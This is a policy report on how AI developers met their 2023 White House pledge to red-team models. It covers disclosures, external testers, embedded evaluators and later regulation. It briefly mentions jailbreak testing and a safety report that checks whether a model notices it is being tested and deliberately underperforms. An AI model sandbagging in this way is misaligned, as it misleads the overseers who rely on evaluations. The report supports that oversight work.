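### What reporters found

The best evidence that external red-teaming took place comes from the testers. Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's GPT models, and reported that the company assembles teams of dozens of paid experts in subjects such as biological weapons and disinformation. But OpenAI already had full marks in the review, so the interviews don't help establish whether the companies still in doubt had their models tested.

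A 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, was more critical. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or "exactly what they are testing for".

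Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI has said that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders may have worked on earlier versions for months before a hurried final check. Neither shows a breach of the pledge, which sets no minimum time for testing.

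Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that the original signatories all said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which earned no point for external testing in the review. The only outside testers Miller names, however, are the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. Miller also noted that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit".

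### What companies told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies about their progress on the White House commitments and on a separate accord about AI in elections. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated only the elections accord, so it has no rating for the red-teaming pledge. Such a rating would have been weak evidence anyway, because the researchers accepted the companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, according to the methodology in the center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

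The center did publish the companies' replies, and several cover red-teaming. The companies sent them in December 2024 and January 2025, around or just after the review's cut-off date, so they are useful for checking the review's scores of zero.

Stability AI wrote that it red-teams its models internally and regularly hires outside vendors to do so. Its zero for internal red-teaming therefore seems to reflect poor disclosure. But it set up its internal program in June 2024, nine months after signing, so it apparently had no organized program for most of its first year under the pledge.

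Inflection's statements about external red-teaming are hard to reconcile. In documents that Wang and colleagues examined, the company said it commissioned outside experts to red-team its models. In November 2024 its chief executive, Sean White, told Miller that it was continuing to work on internal and external red-teaming. Two months later, Inflection described internal exercises to the Brennan Center but said it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams". It may have used outside experts for earlier models and then stopped, but whether or not it did, the review's zero for external red-teaming looks right.

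Palantir answered that it does not focus on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most of the commitments were written for. It sent a guide to testing workflows built on language models instead of a red-teaming program. The guide's worked example is a tool that summarizes medical records for nurses changing shifts, and the guide mentions red-teaming only as one kind of human review. This response strengthens the case for treating the pledge as not applicable to Palantir instead of giving the company three zeros.

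Salesforce reported in an autumn 2024 update that it had improved its red-teaming and that changes had reduced toxic output in one feature, according to FedScoop. A measured improvement in a product is better evidence than a count of exercises, although this improvement concerns only one of the pledge's risk areas.

### The points that large companies lost

**Google** lost its risk coverage point because it left out tool use, a model's ability to operate other software or equipment. Its later documents still don't treat tool use as a separate category of severe risk. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four categories: weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

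Google has nevertheless done safety work on tool use. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, records that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a web browser, to recognize high-stakes actions. This is a safeguard rather than red-teaming, since a company could install one without asking anyone to try to defeat it.

By April 2025, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that a report was coming. When the card appeared, it lacked details of red-teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that this suggested Google hadn't finished its safety testing before release. He said Google might instead have finished but be withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

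Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a later model, from February 2026, gives results for automated evaluations and describes these as "not human evaluation or red teaming". It refers readers to the previous model's card for the approach to evaluation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, is much more extensive. It has one section on independent external safety testing and another on external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, a problem the 2023 pledge did not address.

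**Amazon** has a stronger claim to external red-teaming than its score suggests. Schrantz (2025), replying to the Brennan Center for Amazon, wrote that the company had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods that drew on their expertise in weapons risks and in deception by models. These companies are the kind of specialists the pledge calls for, although helping to develop a method is not quite the same as attacking the model.

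Chatterbox Labs, the one outside tester known by name, tested Amazon's Nova during development for its response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Red Hat, which now owns Chatterbox and has an interest in making the work look good, describes it as one component of Amazon's safety program. Chatterbox did not test for self-replication or tool use, and Schrantz mentions neither. Amazon's zero for external red-teaming therefore looks too harsh, but these accounts do not change the findings on which risks were covered.

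**Meta** gave the clearest answer of the four. A spokesperson told Transformer in 2024 that Meta did not specifically test for self-replication. It did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which the spokesperson described as a possible precursor. This argument has some merit, because a model that can't break into a computer will have trouble copying itself onto one without permission. But the pledge lists cyber capabilities and self-replication separately, so Meta's missing point for self-replication reflects a gap in its testing at the time, not only in what it published.

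Meta's next major release was Llama 4, in 2025. Its model card was about as brief as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune.

**Microsoft** scored zero on two points because the review found no outside experts who had red-teamed its models and no coverage of self-replication. Stein-Perlman had reached the same conclusion about its self-replication testing in 2024. When the Brennan Center asked Microsoft about each of the White House commitments, the company replied only about elections, including grants, training and labels for AI-generated content. Microsoft told Miller that it tests externally, but the article doesn't identify who does the testing. These sources therefore don't change either score.

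### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept up their reporting

Anthropic continued to publish detailed accounts of its testing for weapons risks. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a July comparison of seven developers, rates the system card for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed on biology and chemistry. The card describes more than ten evaluations in 16 pages. In one, an "uplift trial", researchers measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Others included red-teaming by experts from the consulting firm Deloitte and a test of whether the model could design DNA that evades DNA synthesis companies' screening. The same comparison rates Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It lists no biological or chemical testing for R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which did not sign the pledge.

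OpenAI was less consistent. In January 2025 it told the Brennan Center that it regularly published system cards for new frontier systems, and listed those for GPT-4o, o1 and the video generator Sora. A few months later, Fortune reported, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. This may not have broken the pledge, because the July 2023 text is narrow in scope, but a score based only on o1 would not reflect the missing report.

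These lapses also weaken a claim by Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's adviser on AI, who said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report on testing with each major new system. Within eight months, Google had published a report late and OpenAI had released a model without one.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". In 2026, METR gained much closer access to two of the signatories.

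In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

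Both arrangements go beyond the external red-teaming of 2023, because an evaluator inside a company can compare the company's public account of testing with what its staff did. But they don't replace the experts the pledge calls for. The evaluating organizations specialize in AI, not virology or chemical weapons, and the companies still influence what the evaluators examine or publish.

### Whether regulation has replaced the pledge

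President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody rescinded the commitments, which were to last until regulation replaced them. FedScoop asked the sixteen signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said yes.

Three later measures overlap with the pledge:

| Measure | Adversarial testing | Outside testers | Public account of testing |
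|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mandatory for the most capable general-purpose models | Not mandatory under the Act itself | Not mandatory, but regulators can demand records |
| California's SB 53 | Not mandatory by name | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used them | Mandatory summary with each new frontier model |
| US pre-release framework | Government review, if the company volunteers | The government | None |

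Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. Meta declined to sign the code.

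California's law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply even if it reports that no outsiders took part in those assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. That definition leaves out bias and discrimination, which the pledge includes.

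The US framework is the weakest substitute for public disclosure. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but specified that it created no licensing requirement. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, the framework is voluntary and only participating companies may see its details. The participants include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which signed the pledge. Government testers may well find dangers that a company's own staff miss, but an unpublished review doesn't fulfill the promise to disclose red-teaming procedures to the public.

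For the largest developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, European law now covers much of the pledge's testing requirement, and California law covers some of its disclosure requirement. The White House text doesn't specify whether foreign or state regulation releases companies from the pledge. Smaller signatories have a weaker case for being released, because an image generator like Adobe's Firefly or a platform like Palantir's AIP, which runs on other companies' models, is unlikely to meet the thresholds in either law. If the pledge covers those products at all, it remains the companies' main promise to red-team them.
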